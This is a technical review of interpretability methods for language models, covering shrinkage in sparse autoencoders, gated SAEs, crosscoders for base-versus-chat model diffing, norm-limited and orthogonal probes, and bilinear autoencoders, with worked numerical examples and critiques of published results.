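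Shrinkage also depends on column length. If a latent's column has length c and the penalty ignores c, the latent contributes a − λ/(2c). With λ = 1, a latent with a column of length 2 loses 0.25 instead of the 0.5 lost at length 1. Unit-length columns give every latent the same shrinkage, which makes their readings easier to compare, but only while the active latents are at right angles. If two active latents have a cosine of 0.6, their best readings are each 0.31 too low instead of 0.5, so no single correction works for all inputs.

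Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that detecting features requires a sparsity penalty, but estimating their strengths does not. Their two-path encoder, the gated SAE, therefore penalises only the path that decides which latents fire:

reading = (1 if the gate's score is above zero, otherwise 0) × ReLU(magnitude score)

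If a feature's strength is a, the gate's score is a − 0.5 and the magnitude score is a, then a strength of 3 is recorded as 3 and a strength of 0.4 is recorded as zero. The gate removes features below the threshold without lowering the readings of those above it. Because the two paths share their directions, the result is equivalent to JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5.

The gate is harder to train than an ordinary encoder because its on/off step gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore apply the penalty to the positive part of the gate's score. They also require these scores to reconstruct the activation through a copy of the decoder, so that the gate learns to detect useful features. This second task doesn't update the copy, so the penalty's side effects don't reach the real decoder. When they let the task update the decoder, performance fell.

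The researchers tested gated SAEs on a one-layer language model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents so that both kinds used the same training compute. Gated SAEs still gave better reconstructions at the same sparsity, and in many places they needed only half as many active latents for the same quality. Their reconstructions had almost no shrinkage in the models where the researchers measured it. In a blind comparison, raters scored latents 0, 1 or 2 for interpretability, and gated latents averaged 0.13 higher. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26, so it remains unclear whether gated latents are easier to interpret.

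A further experiment showed that L1 affects an SAE's directions as well as its readings. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained ordinary SAE, froze all its directions, and learned only a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but achieved only a small part of the gated SAE's improvement, so most of the gain must have come from better directions. Correcting an L1 SAE's readings after training therefore doesn't necessarily recover what a different penalty would have found. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* likewise treats shrinkage and the recovery of the true directions as separate problems, because correlated features can leave the directions ambiguous even when the readings are right.

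### Crosscoders, where length is the measurement

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two networks at once to find out how they differ. A common use is to compare a base model, trained only to predict text, with a chat model made by training the base model further on conversations. Each latent has one reading but two decoder columns, one for each network. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, training should shrink its base column towards zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths:

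Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two lengths))

Δ is 0.5 when the two columns have equal length and 1 when the base column is zero. Multiplying both columns by 10 doesn't change Δ, so each crosscoder latent still has a free scale. But fixing each column separately at length 1 would make Δ 0.5 for every latent, so it would no longer distinguish them.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined whether Δ measures what it should. They called a latent "chat-only" if Δ was at least 0.9 and "shared" if Δ was between 0.4 and 0.6. The original crosscoder used a weighted L1 penalty, which multiplies each reading by the sum of its two column lengths. Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model.

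They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 0.8 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, so an accurate Δ would be 0.75. If λ = 1 and the two networks' squared errors are added, the penalty reduces each contribution by up to 0.5. The chat contribution falls to 0.3 and the base contribution to zero, so Δ becomes 1. The base model still contains the concept, but its contribution is now part of the reconstruction error.

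The distortion comes from adding the two lengths. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalise the length of the joined column, which is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths. That penalty shrinks both contributions by the same factor, to about 0.35 and 0.18, so Δ stays at 0.75. Two similar-looking penalties can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether a concept is new.

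The other problem, latent decoupling, arises because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones. A shared latent with a reading of 2 and two columns of length 1 has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a reading of 2 and one column of length 1, reconstruct the same activations and have a total penalty of 2 + 2 = 4. A concept's latent can then appear "chat-only" even though a separate latent represents the same concept for the base model.

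To diagnose these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent's readings and its chat direction, and find the multiple β that best fits each network's activations. The ratio of the base β to the chat β should be near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that is equally present in both. They then repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations:

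- A high ratio for the reconstruction errors indicates complete shrinkage, because the base model's share of the concept was left out of the reconstruction. (They leave the latent's own contribution out of the reconstruction when calculating these errors.) In the example above, the ratio is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.
- A high ratio for the reconstructions indicates latent decoupling, because other latents have rebuilt the concept for the base model.

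Two crosscoders, each with 73,728 latents, were trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. One used an L1 penalty, and the other used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest contributions across a batch. Both had about 100 active latents per input. BatchTopK does not directly penalize column lengths, which should reduce complete shrinkage. Two separate latents also count as two toward the number it keeps, which favors one shared latent.

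The L1 crosscoder labelled 3,176 latents chat-only, and the BatchTopK crosscoder labelled 134. Latent scaling gave a ratio above 0.6 for 2,132 of the L1 latents but only one of the BatchTopK latents. Minder and colleagues found the same pattern in four other model pairs, including some that differed only in medical or reasoning training.

| Models compared | L1: labelled specific | L1: false | BatchTopK: labelled specific | BatchTopK: false |
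|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, before and after extra reasoning training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |

The last two rows are weak evidence about BatchTopK's accuracy, because a crosscoder that labels nothing can't make false labels. BatchTopK's low counts also don't mean that it found fewer specific concepts, since for Gemma's base and chat versions, latent scaling gave 301 BatchTopK latents a ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 L1 latents. The L1 crosscoder had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with nearly the same direction, as decoupling predicts. But in some pairs the two latents fired on entirely different inputs, so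 the two models may represent those concepts in the same way and use them in different contexts.

A causal test gave independent evidence. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With all latents included, each crosscoder reduced the difference by 78% over nine tokens near the start of a response, so the two had captured about the same amount of information. For BatchTopK, the half of the leading latents with the highest Δ reduced the difference by 50%, and the half with the lowest Δ reduced it by 6%. For L1, the high-Δ half did no better than the low-Δ half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's.

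Changing the crosscoder's penalty clearly changed what it measured. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders explained similar shares of the variance (85% and 88%) and contained similar information about chat behaviour, but column length was a valid measure of specificity in only one of them. The evidence comes from the middle layers of fairly small models. Crosscoders also can't show whether a chat-only latent is a new concept or an old one that now fires on different inputs.

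BatchTopK has the opposite bias, towards shared latents. A shared latent that reduces each network's error by 0.6 reduces the total by 1.2, so BatchTopK favours it over a specific latent that reduces one network's error by 1. Minder and colleagues tried choosing the top latents separately for each network. This produced more chat-only latents, but the number that passed their tests did not rise. It also increased decoupling.

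The bias is a bigger problem when training changes a network only slightly. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) studied models trained to change in narrow ways, such as holding a false belief or hiding a secret word. They added a loss term for the difference between the model's activations before and after this training, which only latents reserved for differences could reduce. In ten such models, some of the latents with the most extreme length ratios changed the trained behaviour when the researchers added or subtracted their directions. Earlier crosscoders produced no latents with comparable effects, though a simpler method without SAEs did equally well.

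Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a norm constraint to counter the bias. They compared Llama and Qwen, two language models with different designs. In a standard crosscoder, the 500 latents most specific to Llama still had Qwen columns about an eighth as long as their Llama columns. So they set aside some latents for each model and fixed the other model's columns for those latents at zero. On synthetic data with 102 specific concepts, their method found more of the concepts than a standard crosscoder did, but produced more false positives. They accept the extra false positives because missing a dangerous difference in a safety audit is worse than checking a harmless one.

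The researchers chose the column lengths of these reserved latents in advance, so the lengths are no longer evidence that a concept is specific to one model. To test specificity another way, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then compared the effect of adding the original direction to one model with the effect of adding the translated direction to the other. If the translated direction did not reproduce the effect, the latent was probably specific to one model. The reserved latents scored higher on this test than the standard crosscoder's most extreme latents.

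Length ratios also depend on the scale of the networks' activations. If one network's activations are twice as long as the other's, a perfectly shared latent has a Δ of 0.75 or 0.25 instead of 0.5. Minder and colleagues saw a small shift like this because Gemma's chat model has longer activations than its base model. The shift could be larger for networks trained separately. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses Δ to compare two such networks, a standard one and one that sends each input through only some of its parts. Rescaling both networks' activations to the same average length before training would remove this source of error.

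### Norm limits on linear probes

Multiplying a linear probe's w and c by the same positive number does not change the sign of w·x + c, so fixing the length of w only rewrites the probe if its task is just to assign labels. Fixing the length restricts the probe if it also has to give probabilities, because those depend on how far w·x + c is from zero.

Suppose one class lies at 0.1 and the other at −0.1, and the probe has no intercept. A probe with weight 1 classifies every activation correctly, but it gives the correct label a probability of only 52.5%. Its log-loss, the average of −ln(probability of the correct label), is 0.64, only slightly better than the 0.69 from giving each label a probability of 50%. A weight of 50 gives the same labels but lowers the log-loss to 0.007.

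The log-loss of a norm-limited probe therefore depends on the scale of the activations. If another layer stored the same two classes at 5 and −5, a probe with weight 1 would have a log-loss of 0.007. A researcher who compared the layers by log-loss would conclude that only the second represents the property clearly. Learning a single scale factor after training fixes this error, because the probe's direction is already correct.

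With several useful directions, a norm limit can change the direction too. Take an activation with two coordinates:

- The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. On its own, it gives the right label 84% of the time.
- The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with noise of only 0.02. On its own, it is almost never wrong.

A probe with no limit on its length can put a very large weight on the second coordinate and classify nearly everything correctly. If its length can't exceed 1, the weights with the lowest log-loss are about (0.97, 0.24), and the probe is right only 85% of the time. The limit favours the first coordinate because each unit of weight on it moves the output ten times as far as a unit on the second. Rescaling can't fix this probe because it points in the wrong direction.

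The common penalty on squared weights has the same effect to a lesser degree. Rescaling each coordinate to the same variance before training removes the preference in this example. In real activations, high-variance directions may not line up with single coordinates, so rescaling won't always be enough. The failure of a norm-limited probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is absent, since the network may store it in a low-variance direction.

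### Orthogonal structural probes

Some probes are trained to recover a structure instead of a label. The structural probe of Hewitt and Manning (2019) is trained to recover a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. The probe multiplies the difference between two words' activations by a matrix B, and training adjusts B until the squared length of the result is close to the number of links between the two words in the tree.

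In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) rewrote this probe. Any matrix B can be split into a rotation, a separate scaling of each coordinate, and another rotation (where "rotation" includes reflections). The final rotation doesn't affect lengths, so they dropped it. Their probe rotates the activation and then multiplies each coordinate by the corresponding entry of a scaling vector. It can produce the same distances as the original.

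They trained both versions on BERT, an early language model. Besides distance in the dependency tree, they tested depth, the number of links between a word and the top of the tree. They also used random trees as a control, much as Hewitt and Liang used random tags. The scores are rank correlations between predicted and correct values.

| Target | Original probe | Orthogonal probe |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency distance | 0.843 | 0.842 |
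| Dependency depth | 0.856 | 0.858 |
| Random-tree distance | 0.242 | 0.220 |
| Random-tree depth | 0.206 | 0.136 |

The orthogonal probe recovered grammar just as well but memorised random trees less well, so the rewriting made the probe more selective. Both versions can compute the same distances, so the difference must come from training. Removing the rotation as well, which leaves only the scaling vector, does restrict the distances the probe can compute, and it reduced the correlation for dependency distance to 0.513.

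The constraint also makes the scaling vector easier to interpret. In an unconstrained product of two matrices, small numbers in one could offset large numbers in the other, as with an SAE's encoder and decoder. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so the vector has to do all the scaling. Most of its entries fell to nearly zero during training. The probe needed 189 of 1,024 dimensions for dependency distance, but 399 for random-tree distance. A large entry doesn't always mark an important direction, though, because a direction with little variance needs a larger multiplier to have the same effect.

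Limisiewicz and Mareček trained one rotation for several tasks and a separate scaling vector for each task, so they could check whether the tasks used the same dimensions. In BERT's 16th layer, dependency distance used 126 dimensions and distance in a hierarchy of word meanings used 131, with none in common. Separately trained probes would not allow this comparison, because each would have its own rotation.

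Later work uses right angles to represent the grammatical relations themselves. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) trains a linear probe that gives each type of relation, such as subject or object, its own direction at right angles to the others. This lets the probe distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", which a probe based only on distance can't do. The probe's success shows that the relations are separable, but not that the network stores them at right angles, because the right angles may come from the probe's linear map. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) turns the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, into (1, 0) and (0, 1).

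Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, ran the original and orthogonal probes on 32 language models. The two probes' scores agreed closely across models, so the orthogonal form preserved the original's measurements. Over the whole test set, neither score significantly predicted how often a model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one. Both did predict performance on one of 13 grammatical topics, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to. However, a control probe trained on word meanings instead of grammar also predicted performance on a single grammatical task, so this result may be a coincidence.

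## Quadratic latents and the loss of sign

A bilinear autoencoder combines several simplifications so that researchers can analyse its latents from the weights alone. It has no biases and no step like ReLU, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. Each latent multiplies weighted sums of the activation together, so its value is a quadratic function of the activation. Dooms and Gauderis (2025) trained the tool on a small language model in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) extended it to latents with more complex shapes in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*.

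### From a gate to a quadratic function

Many language models contain gated linear units. Such a unit computes two weighted sums, passes one of them through a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies the results to get σ(l·x)(r·x). The first factor acts as a gate, because the output is zero whenever that factor is zero. The simplest bilinear latent leaves out σ:

z = (l·x)(r·x) = x′Wx

Here x′ is x written as a row, and the entry of W in row i and column j is l_i times r_j. If l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), the reading is the product of the activation's two coordinates, so the activation (3, 2) gives a reading of 6.

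Both papers justify dropping σ by citing evidence that doing so barely affects accuracy, but that evidence comes from layers inside networks. Dooms and Gauderis also found that putting nonlinear functions back into the autoencoder made reconstruction worse. Neither result shows whether the latents stay the same.

Without σ, the reading is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, so it is linear in xx′, the table of all these products. Sharkey (2023) had already argued in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that this linearity makes bilinear layers much easier to analyse than ordinary ones. The bilinear autoencoder reconstructs this table instead of x. For an activation of 1,024 numbers, the table has about a million entries, but a rearranged formula gives the reconstruction error without computing them.

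Any quadratic reading can be rewritten as a weighted sum of squares, using directions v₁, v₂ and so on that have length 1 and are at right angles:

x′Wx = a₁(v₁·x)² + a₂(v₂·x)² + …

The latent's rank is the number of nonzero weights. The product x₁x₂ of two coordinates has rank 2, because it equals half the square of (x₁ + x₂)/√2 minus half the square of (x₁ − x₂)/√2. For (3, 2), this gives 6.25 − 0.25 = 6.

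A researcher can calculate these directions and weights without running any data through the tool. They can also add latents without data, because the readings of W₁ and W₂ add up to the reading of W₁ + W₂ on every activation. The sum of two ReLU latents generally isn't another ReLU latent. But the weights show only which activations would give a high reading, not which ones the network produces. Dooms and colleagues still had to look at text to learn that a latent responds to years.

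### Opposite activations

Replacing x with −x changes the sign of both factors in the product, so the reading stays the same. If w·x is 3 for one activation and −3 for another, the squared reading is 9 for both. Adding more latents does not recover the sign, because the pairwise products of entries are the same for x and −x.

A quadratic latent can preserve the relative signs of an activation's coordinates. For example, x₁x₂ is 1 for the activation (1, 1) and −1 for (1, −1). Quadratic latents can therefore have negative readings, but a negative reading doesn't mean that the activation points in the opposite direction from one with a positive reading. One latent in Qwen 3.5 is positive on "for instance" and "for example" and negative on "for" in other contexts. Its positive and negative readings come from different directions in activation space.

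Dooms and colleagues present the loss of sign as an advantage when a direction and its opposite encode a single concept, since an ordinary SAE would need two latents. They refer to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, but opposite directions in those models represented different features, which a squared reading would merge. Dooms and Gauderis found a likely case of this merging when they examined the first four latents of one autoencoder without selecting them. That latent had words like "world" and "global" on one side and "believe" and "think" on the other.

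A single latent can represent both sides and keep the sign. The SAE in *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) keeps the k readings furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. One of its latents was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Zhu and colleagues report better reconstruction than TopK on four language models, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports worse reconstruction on Pythia-160M and DINOv2.

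Contrasts like the one between "man" and "woman" seem to be uncommon. In a blinded audit of signed latents, Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) found that the two sides rarely had opposite meanings that a judge could name. The same was true of nearly opposite pairs of latents in an ordinary gated SAE. Signed latents worked as controls in both directions when the researchers intervened on them, but the pairs did not. Squaring a reading would discard the sign, and would probably merge unrelated concepts more often than two ends of one scale.

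### Adding a constant

Appending a 1 to every activation restores the missing linear terms. The longer activation is (x, 1), and its table of products contains every coordinate of x multiplied by 1. If the latent gives these entries the weights a/2 (they appear twice) and gives the product 1 × 1 the weight c, its reading becomes:

x′Wx + a·x + c

When W and c are zero, this is an ordinary linear reading. In one dimension, the latent (x + 1)² = x² + 2x + 1 equals 4 at x = 1 and 0 at x = −1, so it distinguishes the two inputs.

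Neither paper appends a constant or adds an encoder bias in its equations or pseudocode, and Dooms and Gauderis leave bias terms to future work. The 2026 paper gives each latent a learned offset, but the offset enters only the sparsity penalty and does not change the reading. Omitting the constant therefore restricts the published models.

The activations may already supply a constant. Suppose the first coordinate is always 10 and the second holds a feature of strength u, which can be negative. A latent with l = (0, 1) and r = (0.1, 0) outputs u, including its sign. Subtracting the mean from the activations would make the first coordinate 0, so the latent would output 0 on every input. Centring rescues latents in an ordinary SAE, but it could remove the only source of sign in a bilinear one. The pseudocode in both papers does not subtract the mean, so the trained latents may carry more sign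 information than the symmetry suggests, though neither paper measures how much.

A model might also fail to use an explicit constant. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) recommends adding biases to bilinear layers for tasks with linear structure, but warns that models often learn quadratic patterns instead of using the biases.

### Curved features

A quadratic latent can isolate some features that a linear one cannot. One example is the ring of activations around a central cluster described earlier, which no group of ReLU latents could isolate if all of them had to fire. If the ring has radius 3 and the cluster lies within distance 1 of the origin, the latent x₁² + x₂² equals 9 on the ring and at most 1 in the cluster. The boundary here is a circle, but unequal positive weights on the squares make it an ellipse, and weights of opposite sign make it a hyperbola.

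Without linear terms, all these boundaries are centred on the origin. For example, the squared distance from (3, 0) is x₁² + x₂² − 6x₁ + 9. A latent can't compute −6x₁ unless it has a constant to multiply by x₁.

The sum of squares x₁² + x₂² can be positive when one coordinate is zero. For example, it equals 9 at (3, 0). Dooms and colleagues nevertheless describe such a sum as a detector for both directions together. The product x₁x₂ is closer to a test for both, because it is zero if either coordinate is zero.

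Language models contain curved features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that days of the week form a circle and years a helix in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. Moving an activation along such a curve, for example from Wednesday towards Thursday, smoothly changed the model's predictions.

Ideally, an SAE would represent such a curve with a few latents whose directions span it, and use the same ones for every point. Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE and found that none did this. The SAEs spread each curve over many more latents than its dimension required, with each latent covering a limited stretch that overlapped with neighbouring ones. On the curve representing years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade. The SAEs reconstructed the activations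 well, so they preserved the curve, but it was not visible in any single latent.

A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose a feature forms a circle of radius 1, and an SAE can use only one latent per activation. To keep the error below 0.1, a latent must point within about 5.7 degrees of the activation, so covering the circle takes 32 latents. If two latents can fire at once, four are enough to reconstruct the circle perfectly, with one pointing each way along each of two perpendicular axes.

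Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. For a feature that varies in all directions of a d-dimensional space, with k latents active and k below d, the number of latents needed grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the error allowed relative to the feature's strength. They also prove that an L1 penalty can favour extra latents even when k is large enough. For a unit vector halfway between two axes, the latents along the axes activate at 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41, while a single latent pointing in the vector's direction activates at only 1.

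A single quadratic latent can cover the whole circle, but its value, x₁² + x₂², is the same at every point on it. If the circle holds the months, the reading shows that a month is present but not which one. To identify the month, a researcher has to project the activation onto the latent's two directions. Other quadratic latents in the same plane can narrow down the options, but if the circle is centred on the origin, they all give the same reading for opposite months, such as January and July.

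Dalili and Mahdavi avoid this by grouping decoder directions and keeping a separate reading for each direction in the group. In Mistral-7B, one group contained the full ring of months in calendar order. In an ordinary SAE, they selected 77 latents that respond to month names, and the 12 main ones supplied only 28% of the total activation. On GPT-2, their tool also reduced absorption but made reconstruction somewhat worse. *PolySAE* (2026) instead keeps the encoder linear and adds quadratic and cubic terms to the decoder.

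### Do quadratic latents fire more rarely?

Dooms and colleagues argue from a theorem they prove that quadratic latents are much more selective than linear ones. For a unit vector w and a unit activation x pointing in a random direction, they compare how often w·x and (w·x)² exceed the same threshold τ between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5 and 1,024 dimensions, they calculate that (w·x)² exceeds the threshold only about 10⁻⁵⁶ times as often as w·x does.

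The claimed advantage comes entirely from the choice of thresholds. The quadratic latent fires only if (w·x)² exceeds 0.5, which requires w·x to be above 0.707 or below −0.707, while the linear latent fires whenever w·x exceeds 0.5. A linear latent with a threshold of 0.707 would fire on exactly half of the quadratic latent's region. The same holds for any quadratic threshold τ if the linear threshold is √τ, so the quadratic latent fires twice as often once the thresholds match.

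Which latent fires more often also depends on the scale of the activations. If activations were longer and τ were 4, the linear latent would fire only when w·x exceeded 4, while the quadratic latent would fire when w·x was above 2 or below −2. The quadratic latent would then fire more often, even with equal thresholds.

The figure of 10⁻⁵⁶ is inaccurate because the proof treats w·x as normally distributed, which is a good approximation near the centre of the distribution but not this far out. The exact areas on a sphere give a ratio of about 10⁻⁹⁰, so the gap is larger, but its cause is the same.

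Squaring makes readings look sparser. The two papers measure sparsity with a density score that is 0 when a latent has only one nonzero reading and 1 when all its readings are equally strong. Readings of 3, 1, 1 and 1 have a density of 0.73. Their squares, 9, 1, 1 and 1, have a density of 0.31, although the order of the readings is unchanged. This score therefore can't show whether a quadratic latent is more selective than a linear one.

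### Results on Qwen 3.5

Dooms and colleagues trained three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. In the atomic version, each latent is a single product. In the composite version, latents combine products from a shared pool of 16,384, but only 0.1% of the possible combination weights can be nonzero, an average of about 16 per latent. The quadratic version has no such limit.

| Version | Products per latent | Reconstruction error | Rank of latents |
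|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | 1 | highest | at most 2 |
| Composite | about 16 on average | middle | mostly well described by 5 directions |
| Quadratic | up to 16,384 | lowest | high |

The errors came in this order at every layer tested, and also in tests on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. Dooms and colleagues take the gaps as evidence that concepts occupy many dimensions. But each version loosens the restrictions on the one before, so we would expect roughly this order on almost any data. The ranks also depend heavily on the limit, since the same layer gave low-rank latents with it and high-rank ones without it.

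The bilinear autoencoders also reconstructed better than a TopK SAE with 32 active latents in most layers, after a correction for the different targets (an error in reconstructing x roughly doubles when measured on xx′). But a bilinear autoencoder has no cut-off, so all 8,192 latents can contribute to every reconstruction. When Dooms and Gauderis added TopK, the autoencoder needed more than 500 active latents to compete.

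Visual inspection gives more direct evidence of curved features. Dooms and Gauderis looked at about 50 combinations of latents and judged that most concepts were linear, but that roughly half of the combinations showed some additional nonlinear structure. They chose combinations whose latents interacted strongly, so the proportion may be lower among other combinations.

### Shared subspaces and different latents

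Dooms and colleagues compared bilinear autoencoders trained with different sparsity penalties. Individual latents agreed by only 15–50%, even with the best possible pairing. But the subspaces the latents span together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar.

Both results can hold at once because a subspace has many sets of axes. Suppose one autoencoder has two latents, p and q, at right angles in the space of products, and another has (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2. The two autoencoders give identical reconstructions, so their subspaces agree perfectly, but each latent has a cosine of only 0.71 with its best match in the other autoencoder.

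The 2026 paper's formula for subspace agreement doesn't quite fit this description. As printed, it compares tables of how similar each autoencoder's latents are to one another. If the latents within each autoencoder all had length 1 and were at right angles to one another, the two tables would be identical and the score would be 100%, even if the subspaces had nothing in common. The 2025 formula compares the complete maps from input to reconstruction, which is the right comparison. The figure of over 90% is evidence of a shared subspace only if the researchers calculated it that way.

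Even then, high agreement partly results from the design. If latents can have any rank and there is no sparsity penalty, the best reconstruction keeps the directions in which the products are largest on average. Those directions depend only on the data, so every well-trained run should find the same subspace. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, this agreement is reliability, which does not show that the subspace contains the network's features.

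Bhalla and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary SAEs, where the explanation from linear algebra does not apply. Decoder directions matched poorly across SAE designs, but the readings on a known curve, such as the days of the week, matched well. This is stronger evidence that the tools share something real, because the researchers had identified the curves without using the SAEs. Another training run may still divide up the same curve differently, which is a problem for anyone interpreting single latents.

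### What untying the weights shows

Dooms and Gauderis remark that untying the encoder and decoder had a negligible effect on performance metrics, and the 2026 paper says that tying does not affect reconstruction, but neither gives figures. The result is unsurprising because a bilinear autoencoder is linear in the products. With latents of any rank and no sparsity penalty, a tied version can already reach the best possible reconstruction, so untying the weights cannot improve it.

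Separate weights can still produce different latents from tied ones. For two directions at right angles in the space of products, a tied pair of latents can use the directions themselves, while an untied pair can use the absorbing weights from the earlier parent and child example. Both pairs reconstruct every combination of the two directions perfectly, but when both directions are present at strength 1, the first latent is 1 in the tied pair and 0 in the untied pair. A sparsity penalty could favour either pair, depending on how often the two directions occur together. The remark therefore supports tying to save weights without losing reconstruction quality, but it doesn't show that tied and untied autoencoders find the same structure. Neither paper reports comparing their latents.

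## Testing a simplified tool against the original

Reconstructing activations as well as the original does not show that a simplified SAE measures the same thing, though simplified SAEs are often defended this way. SAEs with the same error can preserve different information, and SAEs that preserve the same information can have latents that track different features.

The parent and child example refutes the second premise. The absorbing SAE and the SAE with the true directions both rebuilt every activation exactly, but when the child was present, the parent's latent fired only in the SAE with the true directions.

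*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that the first premise is also false. If the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), one SAE might rebuild them as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). Both use one latent per activation and have a total squared error of 0.25, but each weakens a different property, which a probe that penalises large weights will then read less well from that SAE's output. Deshpande then added a loss term on GPT-2 that rewards reconstructions from which such probes make the same predictions as they do from the original activations. In three pairs of runs, the term reduced the mismatch in predictions by about 11%, while the reconstruction error hardly changed.

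Small design differences can matter much more than this. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9%. TopK and BatchTopK differ only in how they apply the limit on active latents.

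### A dominant direction

In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few positions in the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these values can put up to 99.9% of an activation's variance along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Centring does not solve this, because the amount of PC1 differs between inputs. If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the share that an SAE misses is:

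total missed = w × (missed along PC1) + (1 − w) × (missed elsewhere)

SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). PC1 held about 99.89% of the total, so the missed part was only 0.11% × 33%, or about 0.04%, of the total variance. A simplified SAE could therefore lose much of what the original captures outside PC1 with no visible change in the total variance explained.

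PC1 also affects which latents seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much deleting each one harmed the model's next-word predictions, then looked for the top 50 in SAEs trained from other seeds. On GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

They attribute this to the many ways latents can rebuild a single direction. Suppose an activation is (10, 0, 0), with PC1 along the first coordinate. One latent pointing along PC1 can rebuild it with a reading of 10. Two latents pointing along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) can rebuild it exactly if each reads 8.33, because their second coordinates cancel. Another seed might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which have a cosine of only 0.36 with the first pair. Deleting one latent of a pair leaves a vector such as (5, −6.67, 0), and the uncancelled part causes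 most of the damage. In four models, removing only the part of each latent's contribution outside PC1 reproduced 88–100% of the damage.

TopK does not favor either solution as long as both fit within k. An L1 penalty is lower for the single latent, whose reading is 10, than for the pair, whose readings add up to 16.7. Delisle and Tan therefore added an L1 term to the TopK loss and trained five seeds on GPT-2 at each penalty strength.

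| Strength of L1 term | Top 50 latents shared between seeds | All latents shared | Active latents | Variance missed outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 13.94% |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 13.89% |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 13.87% |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 13.87% |

Agreement on the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and error each changed by less than 1%. Researchers usually report sparsity and error, and someone who started with the bottom row and dropped the L1 term as redundant would see no sign of a problem in either.

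The proposed mechanism explains only part of the result. If the penalty only replaced groups of partly aligned latents with one aligned latent, partly aligned latents should have become rarer. But their number rose from 65 to 1,307 per SAE, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. With the penalty, however, different seeds mostly learned the same partly aligned latents.

The low agreement also depends on measuring importance by setting a latent to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each nonzero reading with another nonzero reading of the same latent, agreement on GPT-2's top 50 was 83% even without the L1 term. On Pythia-1.4B, the same method gave only 27.5%. In the two Gemma 2 models they tested, where PC1 is less dominant, agreement on the top 50 was about 90% under the original method.

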